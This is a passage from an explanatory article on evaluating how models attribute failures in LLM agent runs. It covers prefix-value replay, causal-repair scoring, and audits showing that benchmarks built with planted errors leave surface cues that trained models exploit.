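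A human annotator, who had a background in software engineering and did not know which runs had failed, got broadly similar results. The annotator marked a step in 23 of 30 failed runs. Two of these steps were decisive, three came too early and 18 came too late. Shen and colleagues could test ten of the marked steps, and the success rate did not fall at five of them. The annotator did much better on successful runs, though, marking a mistake in only one of ten, while the two newest judges marked mistakes in eight. Most of those marks were presumably wrong, because the instructions asked only for errors that spoil the result.

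### What it means when the value does not drop

The two-thirds of marked steps that look harmless by prefix value may still include harmful ones. The prefix value compares what the agent did with what the same agent usually does, so it can miss a mistake in several ways.

M was a mistake, but it has no drop because P had already caused the damage. A mistake that the agent always makes also has no drop, and redrawing it shows no effect. If K were such a mistake, a judge who marked it would be right about how to prevent the wrong refund, but would be counted as marking a step where nothing was lost.

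Chance can also hide a drop. With 16 continuations on each side, a real drop from 0.3 to 0.2 would look like no drop about a third of the time. Shen and colleagues chose 16 because it is just enough to detect a drop of 0.3, so the test could easily miss small drops.

The finding does show that these labels are a poor guide to when to restart a run. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which starting over with the remaining steps has a chance of success at least 0.10 higher than carrying on. They calculated that restarting there would raise the success rate on these tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting wherever a judge marked a mistake would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge.

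That comparison favors the measured restart points. It assumes that a system using them would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed, while a system that follows a judge interrupts every such run that the judge marks. Finding the restart points also takes hundreds of reruns. But restarting does help. Shen and colleagues made 240 fresh starts with the reduced number of steps, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had carried on.

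### Sudden and gradual loss

In the plotting run, almost all of the loss came at one step. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if the largest drop on a smoothed curve is at least half the total of all the drops, and erosion otherwise. By this measure, 17 of the 47 failures were cliffs and 30 were erosion.

In one case of erosion, an agent working on a mathematics library had a success rate of 6 out of 8 after step 5. The rate then gradually declined over more than twenty steps while the agent followed a wrong idea about which function caused the bug. Two judges marked step 7, where the agent formed that idea. The other two marked step 34, where it applied its fix, six steps after the point of no return.

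There may be no good answer to which step was at fault in such a run. Suppose the prefix value falls from 0.6 to 0 in six equal drops of 0.1. Each step accounts for a sixth of the loss, so any rule that picks one step ignores the other five-sixths. In real runs the drops are rarely equal, but they can be so close that a different set of continuations would make a different drop the largest. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time.

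This also makes the figure of 7 out of 188 weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because the measurements could not always identify the step the judges were meant to find. A fairer comparison is the share of the total loss that lies within one step of the judge's answer, which was 16% for the two newest judges and 4% for a random step. So their answers contain a little information about where the run went wrong.

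All these curves come from one kind of task, and the value of a prefix depends on the agent. A better programmer might notice the wrong idea at step 7 and drop it, so the same history would have a different curve. The point of no return also depends on the agent. Naagarajan and Streif found few failed coding runs that the correct repair could no longer fix, judging by whether the tests would pass. Shen and colleagues found a point of no return in all 47 of their failed runs because they asked whether the same agent was still likely to succeed.

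The step limit also matters, since 31% of the continuations failed by reaching it. The judges did about as badly on a second, weaker agent, with no drop at 63% of the tested labels. But more than half of that agent's continuations ran out of steps, so its curves partly reflect how many steps it had left.

### Scoring a diagnosis by whether the repair works

An agent that fails a task every time has no useful prefix-value curve, but its developers would still want to know why it fails. Canale and Soulis built the diagnosis part of ReplayRCA around failures like these. Their agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying compensation for late deliveries. They selected 62 runs, averaging 66 steps, from tasks that the agent had failed again in at least two of three tries. The agent also seldom recovered when they replayed its own action at an early point in the run.

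The diagnosing model is given the whole run and told that the run failed, but not why. It names one step and one action to replace it. The system restores the situation before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It deletes or shortens any free text in the action so that the model can't use it to pass advice to the agent.

As a control, which Canale and Soulis call a placebo, the system also replays the original action five times at the same step. The score is

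causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When the researchers replayed the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time.

Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3. With only 62 runs, none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points when it could reason for longer, so the ranking also depends on the settings.

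In one run, diagnoses that named two different steps both succeeded. The agent had paid the right compensation but had not sent the customer a proper email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five tries, compared with one of five when it sent its own email again. Three models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in one to three of five tries, compared with none when it repeated its original action. The last model changed a refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five tries, compared with three successes in five with its original action, so this diagnosis scored −60.

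We can work out the same score for the refund run and compare it with the drop in prefix value.

| Step | Replacement | Causal repair | Drop in prefix value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Read the current policy | +27 points | 21.6 points |
| M | Read the date correctly | 0 | 0 |
| K | Make the check | +100 points | 10 points |
| R | Pay half the price | +100 points | 0 |

Both columns come from replay, but they rank the steps differently. P has the largest drop because this agent usually reads the right policy, so opening the old one removed most of its chance of success. K has a much smaller drop because the agent was likely to skip the check anyway, but the run always succeeds if the agent is made to do the check. R has no drop because the agent had no chance of success left by the time it made the payment, yet someone who knows the right amount can still fix the run at that step. Anyone who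 uses replay as the standard for judges therefore has to say what the replay should measure.

Canale and Soulis say that their score measures whether a repair works, not where the failure began. If an agent skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, a model can earn full credit by repairing either step. A model that chooses the right step but proposes a clumsy action will score badly, and every model may score low on a failure that needs two corrections. In five of the 62 runs, no model produced a successful repair.

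If Canale and Soulis had scored the same diagnoses by whether they named the step that most of the other models chose, GPT-6 Astra would have come first instead of eighth. Diagnoses that named the most popular step still scored higher on average, with 48.1 points compared with 30.5 for the rest. All the runs came from one simulated shop, and one agent model produced 41 of the 62.

### When researchers plant the error

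Researchers can get labels without asking a judge by planting the error themselves. They take a successful run, make the agent go wrong at a chosen step and let it continue. If the run now fails, they label that step as the one at fault. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, does this by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at a single step. The method is practical for producing thousands of labeled runs. Comparing the original and altered runs is close to a but-for test, but not exactly one, because the agent makes new random choices after the planted error and might have failed for another reason.

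A planted error can leave traces that a natural one would not. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such traces with a very simple classifier that scores each step only by the words in it, without using the task or the rest of the run. It cannot compare a claim that a book is ready to be placed with an earlier step in which the agent failed to find the book, so it should miss errors that only such a comparison reveals.

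Yet it picked the labeled step in all 311 runs of a Who&When Pro agent that does household tasks in a text game, and in 95.2% of another agent's 3,276 runs. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole run, picked the labeled step in only 58.8% of the household runs. Xu and Gao can't tell whether the wording shows that a mistake was planted or whether the agent stated its mistakes plainly enough to recognize from one step. Either way, a high score doesn't show that a judge compared the steps.

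The household runs had a second cue that revealed the labeled step. The agent wrote down its reasoning up to and including the planted error, but not after it. Choosing the last step with any reasoning, without reading that reasoning, would find the labeled step 99.7% of the time.

Models trained on such labels can learn this pattern. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the household runs, and both models named the labeled step in at least 99.7% of the runs not used in training. Xu and Gao then filled in plausible reasoning after the error without changing the error itself. The trained models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the accuracy of two larger models without this training fell by at most 9. The trained models would probably do poorly on natural failures, where reasoning continues to the end.

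A second benchmark, AFTraj, contains both kinds of failure, which makes it possible to compare them.

| First faulty step named correctly | 108 planted errors | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Classifier that gets one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |

The tie in the last column depends on the mix of natural and planted failures. GPT-4.1 would win easily with more natural failures and lose with more planted ones. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because all the coding failures in the test were planted and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of work. But when Xu and Gao compared planted and natural failures on similar tasks, the words of a single step still helped a classifier find the planted errors but not the natural ones.

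The third benchmark, Aegis, tests how well models identify the agents at fault, and its results show that the scoring method can mislead too. On a common measure that gives partial credit, accusing every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, accusing every agent was right 1.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 20.7%.

These audits are a reason for caution about the field's highest scores. *ReCast* names the labeled step in 91.4% of the Who&When Pro runs but in only 45.4% and 33.3% of the two kinds of run in Who&When. This gap does not prove that *ReCast* relies on traces of the planting, because Xu and Gao did not test it and it had trained on other runs from Who&When Pro. Xu and Gao also did not rerun any agents in their tests. Measuring the prefix value just before and just after a planted error could show whether the error took away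 the agent's chance of success.
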